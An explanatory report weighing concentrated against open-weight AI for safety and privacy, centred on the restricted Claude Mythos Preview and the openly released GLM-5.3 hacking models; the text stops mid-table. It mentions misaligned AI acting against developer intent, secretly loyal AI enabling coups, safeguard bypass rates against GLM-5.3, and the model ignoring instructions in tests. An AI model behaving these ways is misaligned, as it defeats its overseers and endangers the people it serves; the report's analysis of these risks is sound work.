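# Concentrated or Widely Distributed AI: Which Is Safer, Which Is More Private, and How the Answer Changes Over Time

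## What can be concentrated, and what safety and privacy mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) is concentrated when a few organisations build, run and control it, and distributed when many people and organisations hold and run it for themselves. Most systems in use in 2026 are between the two, with one company training a model, several others running it on their servers, and millions of people deciding what to ask of it. Researchers, companies and governments disagree about which arrangement is safer and which protects privacy better, partly because "concentrated", "safe" and "private" each have several meanings.

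A model's weights are usually what people hold or withhold. They are the numbers the model learns in training, and they determine how it turns an input into an answer. Whoever has the weights can run the model and alter it. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. With a closed model, the weights stay with the developer or its cloud partners, and everyone else sends requests to a service and gets answers back. "Open-weight" means less than "open source". According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), most developers who publish weights keep back the training code and the data.

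### Development, service and control

An online essay, *Distinguishing ways AI can be "concentrated"*, separates three kinds of concentration that people often confuse. Development is concentrated when few organisations build the leading models, service when few run models for other people, and control when few decide what the models do. Control can range from a single government commanding every major system to billions of users each setting their own tasks.

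Concentration is easiest to measure in development. According to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), institutions in the United States produced 59 notable models in 2025, those in China 35 and those in the rest of the world 13. The report attributes 91% of notable models to private firms. Service looks concentrated too, since the panel puts the combined share of the three largest firms above 60% both in cloud computing and in selling access to large models over the internet. There is no comparable statistic for control, but according to the essay, users still hold a good deal of it because they choose what the systems work on.

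One company can develop an AI model that several companies serve. The Chinese company Z.ai built GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, and OpenRouter's *Z.ai* page for the model lists different companies that host it. OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI services, sends each request to a host that fits the customer's preference on price or speed.

A closed model can also have several hosts. Only Anthropic develops Claude, but customers can use it through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers it through a service called Bedrock. AWS's *Data protection* page explains that AWS copies each model into accounts the developer cannot enter, so the developer sees neither prompts nor answers. Anthropic still sets terms. To use two recent models, Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, customers must let AWS keep their prompts and answers for up to 30 days and let AWS staff review them,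 according to AWS's *Data retention* page. Bedrock rejects requests from customers who have not agreed, unless they have an exemption, and Anthropic decides who is eligible for one.

A commenter on the essay objected that the three kinds of concentration are linked, because whoever dominates development or service can cut everyone else off and so always has control. The author replied that Amazon could in principle seize the servers its customers rent, but it depends on their money and has contracts with them, so in practice the customers decide what runs. The author also conceded that a government might turn out to have had real control all along, if it could nationalise the companies. Bedrock partly supports both views. Customers choose Claude's tasks from day to day, but the developer decides on what conditions anyone may use it at all, and spreading the service over three clouds has not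 removed that power.

### The range of access

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of release, from fully closed, where nobody outside the company can access the model, to fully open, where anyone can copy it. It identifies a tension across these levels between concentrating power and reducing risk. Privacy also depends on whose machine runs the model, so the table below separates some arrangements that a list of release methods would group together.

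| Arrangement | Who can see the data | Who can stop misuse | Can the developer undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | The developer | The developer | Yes |
| Vetted partners using a service | The developer or its cloud partner, depending on the contract | The developer, which picks the partners and can drop them | Yes, though partners keep what they have already learned |
| Public service | The company running the service | That company, sometimes under the developer's rules | Yes |
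| Licensed copy on the customer's machines | The customer | The customer; the developer mainly through the contract | Partly: the developer can end the licence but relies on the customer to delete the copy |
| Open weights | Whoever runs a given copy | Whoever runs that copy | No |
| Model on a phone or laptop | The user, unless an app sends data elsewhere | The user, and to some extent the maker of the app or device | No for open weights; partly for a model that the maker can update or withdraw |

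The upper rows share a feature that researchers call structured access. The term comes from Shevlane, and *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes it as offering capabilities through a controlled interface, so that the developer can enforce its rules, watch for violations and withdraw access. The drawback is that someone must be able to monitor use. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) notes that hosted access may expose prompts and answers to the provider, while downloadable weights allow local control but let users modify the safeguards.

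Safeguards here are measures against misuse. Developers train some into the model's weights, such as refusing to help with a bomb. Others, such as automated filters, monitoring and account closures, operate on the provider's servers. Someone who downloads the weights is no longer subject to the measures on the servers, and can remove the trained refusals by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on chosen examples. Fine-tuning can also weaken safeguards by accident. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data weakened a model's safety training.

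Developers can build some defences into the weights they release. They can leave dangerous material out of the training data, and Bengio and colleagues report that this can prevent harmful fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added afterwards, though it may weaken some useful abilities. Commey argues that even removable safeguards have some value because they deter casual misusers who won't take the trouble to remove them. None of these defences restores the developer's ability to see how people use the model. The United Nations panel rates the developer's power to limit misuse as "almost none" for open-weight models and "maximum but currently insufficient" for closed ones.

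A developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but cannot take them back. Websites that host models can take down a dangerous one, and Bengio and colleagues think this stops many casual users, but a determined person can find a copy saved earlier. If thieves stole a closed model's weights, the developer could not take those back either, though as of December 2025 there was no confirmed public case of such a theft.

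The table needs two qualifications. Open weights do not by themselves keep data private, because someone who uses GLM-5.3 through a hosting company sends prompts to that company, much as a Claude customer sends them to a cloud. Being allowed to download a model also doesn't mean being able to use it. Solaiman (2025) observes in *Access Considerations for Generative AI Systems Beyond Release* that an open-weight model may be useless to people without the hardware to run it, while a closed model with a simple interface reaches huge numbers of people, including dangerous ones. For example, the man who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck in January 2025 had used ChatGPT. Tse and colleagues expect the added danger from the largest open-weight models to come mostly from well-resourced groups, since running and altering these models takes a lot of computing power and skill.

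### Safety from whom, and from what

Bengio and colleagues call a system safe if it is unlikely to cause harm, "whether through malicious misuse or system malfunctions". Misuse means that a person deliberately uses AI to do harm, for instance by breaking into computers or defrauding people. Malfunctions include both accidents and misaligned behaviour. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes accidents, in which the system does harm without realising it, from misalignment, in which the system takes actions that it knows its developer did not intend. Ordinary engineering, such as testing, works much better against accidents than against misalignment, because in an accident the system is not working against the tester.

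The definition leaves out a danger directly relevant to concentration, that whoever controls the AI may abuse that power. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* considers AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking. It names leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to use such systems to seize a country. They might have an AI workforce loyal only to them, AI with secret loyalties that are hard to detect, or abilities that nobody else can get. The usual protection against misuse is a provider monitoring its customers. Even if a coup counts as misuse, with the head of state as the malicious user, that protection does little when the threat is the provider or the government with power over it.

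Concentration affects these dangers differently. It helps prevent misuse by outsiders, because a provider can refuse a request or close an account. It also makes faults easier to fix, because the host of a closed model can correct a flaw for every user at once, while the developer of an open-weight model must rely on others to install the correction. Open weights partly make up for this by letting many more researchers look for flaws.

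The evidence on misaligned behaviour is thinner. Tse and colleagues do not count loss of control among the risks that open release worsens, saying there is no substantial evidence of such an effect. Z.ai co-wrote that framework and, as a publisher of open-weight models, has an interest in the conclusion, although the framework states the misuse risks plainly. The essay on concentration argues that distributed control helps, because a single misaligned AI taking over the world is less plausible if many users direct many systems towards different ends. That argument seems to need diversity in development as well. If most of those systems derive from the same few models, they may share the same hidden fault no matter how many people direct them, and Tse and colleagues warn of this kind of correlated failure.

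Widely distributed AI, by contrast, tends to be safer against abuse of power. Chatham House, the London policy institute, published an essay that objects to equating closed AI with responsible AI, because concentrated power is itself a basic risk of the technology. The essay calls most other AI risks "uncertain, extrapolated and exaggerated". That judgement has become less credible as evidence of misuse has grown, but the point about power does not depend on it. Even so, open weights cannot guarantee a balance of power, because an organisation with far more computing power can run far more copies of the same model.

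### Privacy from whom

Bengio and colleagues define privacy as a person's right to control how others access or process data about them. Whether concentrated or distributed AI protects it better depends a good deal on who those others are.

A hosted service's provider handles what users type and may keep it. Some providers offer zero data retention, a promise not to keep prompts and answers after processing a request. The details vary by host, even for the same model. Microsoft offers Claude customers an option under which Anthropic retains nothing after the request, which implies that Anthropic may otherwise keep the data. On Amazon's cloud, Anthropic does not receive the data.

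A government may demand the data an AI provider has stored, or use AI to watch people. The United Nations panel notes that AI creates incentives to collect and keep large amounts of data, and that concentrated AI capacity raises concerns for democracy and human rights where legal limits are weak. When people run a model on their own devices, officials have no central store of data to request, though they may still search the devices.

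Large collections of data also attract thieves. *A Perspective on Decentralizing AI*, by Singh, Lu and colleagues, cites breaches of centralized health records as a reason to leave data where it originates. A person's own laptop may be easier to break into than a cloud company's servers, but each break-in exposes fewer people.

Finally, other people can use AI to fake an intimate picture of somebody, assemble a profile from scattered traces online, or break into a phone. According to the UN panel, the vast majority of targets in deepfake pornography are women. The victim may never have used an AI system, so account settings and providers' promises don't protect her.

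User privacy protects the people who use an AI system, and bystander privacy protects the people whom others use it to watch, profile or hack. Suppose a man wants a sexual image of a colleague. If he asks a hosted service, a filter may block the request, and the provider's records may later help to identify him. If he runs an altered open-weight model on his laptop, nobody else sees the request. Tse and colleagues add that he can remove any hidden mark identifying the picture as AI-made. His nearly complete privacy is a large part of why his colleague's is unprotected. Singh and colleagues, who favour decentralisation, accept that anonymity can shelter bad actors. They propose a network of well-equipped "super-nodes" to enforce rules without exposing individuals, which would reintroduce a little concentration.

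The two kinds of privacy do not always conflict. People tell chatbots about their relatives, patients and employees, so a leak of stored conversations harms bystanders as well as users. Processing conversations locally protects both. A police force with exclusive use of a powerful model could threaten everyone's privacy.

### The common claim

The usual view is that concentration helps safety and distribution helps privacy. This is partly right, because the company that runs a service can see misuse and stop it, but the same access lets it see its users' private business. However, this view mainly covers misuse by outsiders and privacy from the provider, with little about abuse by the people in charge or about bystanders.

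In a real case, one can ask how the arrangement affected safety and then privacy, each time naming the danger and who was protected from it. One can then ask whether stronger models or better privacy technology would change the answers.

The stronger a model is, the more harm a mistaken release can do. Bengio and colleagues accept that the benefits of open weights may outweigh the added risk for models too weak to be dangerous, but fewer models fit that description as capabilities grow. Commey stresses that withholding a model delays only people who cannot get the same capability elsewhere. The safety gained by restriction therefore also depends on what rivals have already released.

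Privacy technology could let people use somebody else's computer while exposing less of their data to its owner. Confidential computing, for example, processes data inside protected hardware that is meant to keep even the machine's operator from reading it. Singh and colleagues considered secure computation across many people's separately held data still infeasible in practice, but protecting a single user's request to a single service is easier. If confidential computing works, a concentrated service could offer some of the privacy of a local model. However, its operator could no longer check prompts for misuse unless the checks also ran inside the protected hardware.

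## Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3: one capability, restricted and then released

A provider's power to check requests matters most when a model can do serious harm. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes it as strikingly capable at computer security. Anthropic gave access only to selected defenders, through a programme called Project Glasswing. On 14 August Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, announced GLM-5.3, which has similar skills. After a two-week delay it let anyone download the weights, so people could use the model without a provider checking their requests.

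The ability has two parts, finding vulnerabilities and building exploits. A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an intruder could use, and an exploit is working code that uses it. Epoch AI, a research organisation, cautions against confusing the two skills. According to *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic was most concerned that Mythos Preview could turn flaws into the building blocks of an attack and then combine them into a complete one. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) calls Mythos Preview the first model able to do this on its own.

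The two releases are natural to compare, but they differed in more than openness. The second came after four months of warning and repair, and from a different company with weaker safeguards.

### What defenders did with the head start

Anthropic restricted the model to give defenders preparation time, the period in which they can act before a dangerous capability becomes widely available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in important software by 22 May. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, found 2,000 bugs in its own critical systems, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. The programme later added about 150 more organisations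 in over 15 countries, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body.

It is harder to establish how many of these flaws were repaired, because Anthropic gives no total for the partners' own software. Its detailed figures come from a separate search of more than 1,000 open-source projects. Anyone can read and reuse the code of these projects, which often depend on volunteers.

| Serious flaws in open-source projects, as of 22 May 2026 | Number |
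|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's own estimate of high or critical flaws | 6,202 |
| Of these, flaws that people had checked | 1,752 |
| Checked flaws that proved real | 1,587 |
| Checked flaws that proved real and were high or critical | 1,094 |
| High or critical flaws reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Reported flaws that maintainers had patched | 75 |

The 530 reports include 175 that Anthropic passed on unchecked because maintainers preferred to have them at once, so the severity of those 175 is the model's estimate. Maintainers had patched about 14% of the serious flaws they knew about. The share was lower for flaws of all severities combined. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) relays the company's count of 1,596 reported flaws in 281 projects, of which 97 (6%) had patches.

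The Cloud Security Alliance also divides those 97 patches by the 10,000 discoveries to get a repair rate below 1%. This is misleading, because the partners made the 10,000 discoveries, while the 97 patches are for vulnerabilities found in the open-source search. Companies seem to repair their own code much faster. In three weeks, customers of another Anthropic product used Claude Opus 4.7, a generally available model, to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic attributes the speed largely to the customers fixing their own software.

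Anthropic says the open-source count is low because it was early in the 90 days the industry customarily allows before publishing a flaw, because some maintainers patch without announcing it, and because many maintainers were overloaded. Serious bugs took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down its reports.

In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the well-known security writer Bruce Schneier calls the programme a fantastic public-relations move, finds the shortage of patches odd and objects that Anthropic withholds the details. He also denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. His objection about the details has a partial answer, since outside security firms did most of the checking and about nine in ten of the flaws proved real, though only 62% of those checked were as serious as the model had estimated. Axios'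 *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) gives some support to his claim about Mythos, reporting that researchers could already find many of the same bugs without such models. But Anthropic restricted the model because it could build attacks, and the outside evidence for that ability is stronger. The UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of its simulated multi-step attacks.

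These counts cover only the first third of the head start, so it is uncertain how much it had achieved by the time it ended. GLM-5.3 followed Mythos Preview by a little over four months, within the usual lag of four to seven months that AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives for recent open models. The 90-day period for every flaw found by 22 May would have run out by 20 August, about a week before Z.ai was due to publish GLM-5.3's weights. Maintainers who kept to the 90 days therefore had just enough time to write a fix, but their users had much less time to install it.

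### The dispute of July 2026

Meanwhile, cheaper open models were gaining ground. In June, Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which rivalled leading closed models as an agent at roughly half the running cost, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). By late July, some US officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models.

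The industry replied on 24 July with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), signed by more than 200 organisations. Some signatories, such as Meta, Mistral and Hugging Face, publish or host open-weight models. OpenAI and Google, whose strongest models are closed, also signed, as did Cloudflare and Cisco, two of Anthropic's Glasswing partners.

The letter's signatories accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control of the weights and modified versions are hard to trace. But they think prohibition is the wrong response. They argue that attackers will have advanced AI, so defenders need comparable models to detect and simulate attacks. They also argue that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot see, and that relying on a few closed providers creates single points of failure. On privacy, they say that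 organisations running their own models keep control of their data.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, answered on 27 July that his company had never advocated a ban. He calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. His main fear is that an authoritarian state will build the most powerful AI, whether or not it publishes the weights. His secondary fear is misuse in cyberattacks or biological attacks. He thinks open models may be riskier here, but that a ban on American businesses using them would miss the attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate companies.

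Amodei instead wants tighter controls on selling advanced chips to China, action against industrial-scale distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one), and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Some critics had accused Anthropic of using safety to protect its business. Amodei points out that he opposes the ban even though it would have shielded American AI companies from competition. That is a reasonable answer, but his own proposals would still give Anthropic some commercial advantage, because limits on chips and distillation would also hold back its Chinese rivals.

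The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Amodei rejects the idea that broad access "necessarily" helps defenders more than attackers, but the signatories qualify their boldest claims about safety with "may". Both sides favour testing, but they differ over what should trigger a restriction. The signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", while Amodei wants the decision to depend on tests before release. The difference is tolerable for a hosted model, because a provider that learns of harm can still shut off access. With published weights, a rule triggered by demonstrated harm takes effect only after the one effective remedy, restricting access, is no longer possible.

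### GLM-5.3 puts the argument to the test

Three weeks after the letter, Z.ai provided an example with GLM-5.3. Researchers from Tsinghua University founded the company in Beijing in 2019, and it listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026, according to CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai had deliberately trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments.

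For two weeks, Z.ai took an approach similar to Anthropic's, giving access only to selected security partners and withholding the weights while it tested and strengthened its protections. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary limit with the approach of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models. The two weeks gave Z.ai time to adjust the model, but patching a single serious bug takes about as long, so everyone else had very little time to prepare.

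Baptista and Chen, reporting for Reuters, write that Z.ai presented the launch as a challenge to restricted access, arguing that open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced defensive tools, not just a few closed-model companies. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports the company's count of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 projects, some of them about 40 years old. Like Glasswing's total, this is the number of vulnerabilities found, whether or not they have been fixed.

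Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a benchmark built from known vulnerabilities in real software. Mythos Preview had scored 83.1% in Anthropic's tests, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. The scores are nearly equal, but each developer ran its own test, and GLM-5.3 did less well on other security benchmarks. The CyberGym scores also don't show whether GLM-5.3 could match Mythos Preview at building complete attacks.

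Anthropic tested that more directly and published its results on 29 September. By the reported count, GLM-5.3 produced an exploit in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview. If both models had the same number of tries, a difference of six could easily be due to chance. The smaller GLM-5.3 Flash assembled a reliable attack on the Chrome browser for $20.40 at Z.ai's prices, according to a September 2026 report by Le Fil IA, a French news site written by AI agents. That is the price of one success, so it doesn't show the average cost of breaking into something.

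Fasano and colleagues found that simulated attackers got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts, whereas the same methods failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Stronger safeguards would have helped mainly on Z.ai's own service, because anyone who downloads the model can remove them.

Anthropic has an interest in GLM-5.3 looking dangerous, because it sells a closed competitor and the danger makes its own caution look wiser. However, the central finding has other support. CAISI published its assessment on 17 September, twelve days before Anthropic published its own findings, and judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity. CAISI's July assessment of GLM-5.2 gives an idea of its methods. For that assessment, the centre ran its own tests of capabilities, security and safeguards, considered the developer's scores, and compared the model with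 earlier American and Chinese ones.

CAISI belongs to a government that is competing with China over AI, so results from elsewhere are useful. Japan's AI Safety Institute found on 30 October that GLM-5.3's ability to write exploits was more than double its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reported that Irregular, a private security research firm, gave the model 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and it completed three of them at least once. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, though still behind the leading models. Completing an attack once doesn't show that the model is dependable, but an attacker who can try cheaply and often may not need it to be. In separate tests the model repeatedly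 ignored instructions, which is a safety problem even for honest users.

None of these tests measures harm to real victims. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher whose publication Interconnects is among the letter's signatories, replied on 6 October that little serious harm had been publicly traced to GLM-5.3. The Japanese and American tests that came out later that month do not contradict him, because they measure what the model can do. His point deserves weight, since people who warn of a flood of attacks should be able to say when they expect it. But the weights had been out for less than six weeks when he wrote, and harm is difficult to trace to a model. A victim seldom learns which model helped an intruder, and a copy on the intruder's own machine sends no records to a provider. A better measure would be the overall number and cost of break-ins, which would rise even if no one could identify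 the model responsible.

Attackers' lack of skill could also explain a quiet start after a release. Axios reported in June that their skill lagged behind the tools they could already download. If so, the danger grows for some time afterward, as criminals learn to use the model and build it into their routines.

### Software: defenders gain, but later

Once developers fix a software flaw, exploits for it no longer work against anyone who installs the fix. Developers can also search their code for flaws before they publish it, when no attacker has seen it. These are good reasons to expect that capable models will eventually make software safer. Anthropic expects this too, but it worries about the interim, when AI finds flaws faster than people patch them.

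Attackers take advantage of that delay. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) explains that much real-world harm comes from publicly known flaws, which intruders use against machines that lack the update. The patch shows them where to look. A burst of repairs like Glasswing's therefore protects people who update promptly but may, for a while, endanger those who do not. The danger is greater if a model that is good at writing exploits becomes freely available at the same time, as happened in August.

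Exploits are only part of a criminal's work. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that no single task holds back most of the criminal economy. Private agents could help with many tasks at once, from breaking into a network to staying inside it. If he is right, withholding the best exploit-builder matters less than withholding a fairly good general agent, and by June it was already too late to do the latter.

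Z.ai's strongest argument concerns the defenders who were not invited to join Glasswing. Even after its expansion, Glasswing served only about 200 organisations, a tiny part of the world's software developers. Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, had used GLM-5.2 in its own defence, according to Axios. But defenders need a capable model, not necessarily its weights. Anthropic says that generally available models can already find large numbers of flaws, and a broad hosted service can serve small teams while monitoring for abuse. Open weights have a narrower advantage for people who cannot send their code outside, cannot afford the service, or find that its filters refuse legitimate security work. Anthropic concedes the problem with filters by running a programme that lifts some safeguards for verified professionals.

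So wide access to hacking ability probably helps attackers more at first and defenders more in the end. How long attackers keep the advantage depends much more on how fast people repair and update their systems than on how fast they find flaws. Restricting access helps most when defenders use the time to make repairs. Attackers may never lose the advantage against equipment that almost nobody updates.

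### Biology: fewer defenders and a slower defence

Amodei argues for treating biology differently because an attack could be much faster than the defence. He fears that sufficiently capable models might let someone use widely available materials to quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon. A software update can reach most machines in days, but defending people would take years even in the best case, as with Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop and supply Covid-19 vaccines.

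His argument also seems stronger when we consider who the defenders are. Almost every organisation has software to protect, so a short list of vetted defenders leaves most of them out. Far fewer institutions can develop and mass-produce a vaccine, and a provider could plausibly vet them, so restricting a dangerous biological capability would weaken defence much less. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data also works better for biology than for hacking, since most users would hardly miss the most dangerous biology, whereas finding bugs is part of ordinary programming.

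The case rests on reasoning about an attack that has not happened, and Amodei does not present it as proven. He says testing before release should settle the question. The signatories could fairly answer that a hypothetical attack is no reason to restrict a model that gives would-be attackers no real help. But if tests did show substantial help, the argument that wide access strengthens defenders would be much weaker in biology than in software, and I would not apply the Firefox results to biology.

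### The arithmetic of many holders

Biology is also where the number of holders matters most, since a single misuse could be enough. Suppose that each holder of a dangerous capability has the same small chance *p* of misusing it over some period, whatever the others do. One holder refrains with probability 1 − *p*, and all *N* of them refrain with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*. The chance of at least one misuse is therefore

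1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

If *p* is one in a million, the chance is about 0.01% for 100 holders and 63% for a million. For small groups, doubling the number of holders roughly doubles the risk. For a million holders to pose the same total risk as 100, *p* would have to be ten thousand times lower, or one in ten billion. No method of screening people comes close to that, and anyone can download open weights without being screened.

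The formula supports restriction, but it leaves out a lot, including theft. If 100 organisations each hold a copy of the weights, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of having it stolen, the chance of at least one theft is about 9.5%, far above the 0.01% chance that a holder turns bad. After a theft, nobody knows how many holders there are. Partners that use a model through a service avoid part of this problem, because they have no weights to lose and the provider can close a stolen account.

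Holders also differ in skill. If only 1,000 people in a million could carry out an attack even with the model's help, the chance of an attack falls from 63% to about 0.1%. Better models raise that chance again by doing more of the skilled work, so the danger can grow even with the same number of downloads and the same holders.

People also don't act independently, since a war or a widely shared set of instructions could tempt many holders at once. This correlation makes it more likely that no one misuses the capability, but it makes the bad case worse. Suppose *p* is equally likely to be two in a million for everybody or zero for everybody. The average is still one in a million, but the chance of at least one misuse among a million holders drops to about 43%. If *p* turns out to be two in a million, the expected number of misuses is two instead of one.

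Finally, the formula leaves out defenders. A holder who repairs a common flaw removes an opportunity from every attacker, and more holders may mean more repairs. This omission is serious for software. The chance of at least one misuse is also a poor measure there, because criminals break into computers every day. Total harm matters more, and it could fall even as the number of attackers rises. The chance of even one misuse is a much better measure for an engineered pandemic.

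### Whose data the two releases protect

GLM-5.3 has a privacy advantage for its users. Companies can run it on their own machines, so they can scan unreleased code without showing the code, or any flaws in it, to anyone else. A hosted model exposes both to whoever runs the service, under whatever retention terms apply. Running the model themselves gives companies the control over data that the July letter promises, and this may determine which model a bank or a hospital chooses.

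Many people will lose this advantage because they will have to use a hosting company. Even GLM-5.3 Flash has 320 billion weights, far more than an ordinary laptop can handle. Before Z.ai confirmed that it had made Flash, the model was popular on OpenRouter under the name Ox Alpha, so people were sending prompts to a model whose developer they did not know.

Bystanders have more to lose from the same release. An intruder running a private copy gets the same confidentiality as the bank, and he is often after other people's messages, medical records or photographs. A security specialist in SecureWorld's *Alert* expects cheap open-weight hacking tools to hit older networked cameras, door-access systems and building controls hardest, because their owners often lose track of them and seldom patch them. The people those cameras film did not choose the software and cannot update it.

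Restricted access protected some bystanders in the meantime. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a security library on billions of devices, that would have let an attacker set up a convincing copy of a bank's or an email provider's website. The maintainers have since patched it. Anyone whose device has the update is safer, including people who have never used an AI model. Devices without the update remain vulnerable to attackers, who can now download a model to help them.

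## How long restricted access lasts

Project Glasswing's defenders had Mythos Preview for a little over four months before GLM-5.3 offered similar abilities to anyone who could run it. That interval is an example of the open-closed gap, the time between a capability appearing in a closed model and appearing in an open-weight one. In July 2026 AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, published its first public estimate of the gap for hacking. It estimated that recent open models trailed closed ones by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

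### How AISI measured the gap

AISI tested two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro, which is made by the Chinese company DeepSeek. It gave them 70 short tasks in skills such as cryptography and finding flaws in websites. Someone with a technical background but little security experience could typically solve the easiest 18, while the hardest eight require an expert with at least ten years' practice. Each model had five attempts at each task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt.

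A much longer test, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 computers. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens, and AISI averaged the number of steps it completed. For both tests, AISI then looked for an earlier closed model with a similar result and counted the months between the two releases.

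GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as the best closed models of February. On the network it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. These two comparisons put it 4 to 7 months behind. V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks, but on the network it did worse than a closed model seven months older that was not among the best at hacking. The range of 4 to 7 months therefore applies to the best open model, not to open models in general. The best open model is the right one to watch because attackers can choose which model to download.

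The open models were also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on the network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On short tasks that both models being compared solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17, while V4-Pro cost $0.28 and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. For the price of one full Opus run, an attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro, though V4-Pro would usually get stuck sooner. AISI ran the open models through other hosting companies, so real costs may differ.

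AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, so it may have slightly underestimated them. It treats the network result as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has few such networks and cannot tell whether a stalled model lacked hacking skill or lost track of a long task. The networks also had no active defenders. The study covers only hacking, not other areas such as biology.

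The comparison also did not extend to the newest closed models. GLM-5.2 matched models from before April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps AISI had ever recorded. AISI warned that its result could not be used to predict whether open models would make similar jumps.

### Is the gap narrowing or widening?

An early answer came the same month from tests of Kimi K3, a model by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In a joint assessment, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that it reached step 17 of the network attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. The institutes also tested models on 41 known flaws in the engine that runs web pages' code in Chrome. The best closed models turned an average of 20 into exploits that let an attacker run any code, while Kimi K3 produced no such exploits. The tests were preliminary and used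 few benchmarks, but differences this large are unlikely to be noise.

Moonshot's next model reached that level too. According to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), it matched Anthropic's Mythos 5 on three new networks with stronger security. Mythos 5 dates from June, and Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published its weights in November, so the gap was about four months for using the model and five for downloading it. In December, AISI concluded that the gap had stayed roughly the same since July.

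Meanwhile, the leading closed models had become more capable again. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest simulated network in every completed run. Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy has no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had spent five months building the network, and the fastest attack took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). The median run for GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168 (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*).

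Zorz also lists the conditions that helped the models. AISI had disabled their safeguards, nobody was watching the network for intruders, and a mistake in the router's settings gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. A real company would probably be harder to break into. But these conditions don't explain why the new models succeeded where GPT-5.6 Sol failed. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a similar jump, with the average success rate on its simulated attack scenarios rising from 27% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% with GPT-6 Astra.

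Other researchers have measured the gap with different tests. *Open-weight models* collects Epoch AI's estimates for general ability, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* applies a similar index to hacking. *How far behind are open models* combines 17 benchmarks of various abilities, some with public questions and some with private ones.

| Estimate | Ability | Gap in months |
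|---|---|---|
| AISI, open models of January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6–10 |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | About 3 |
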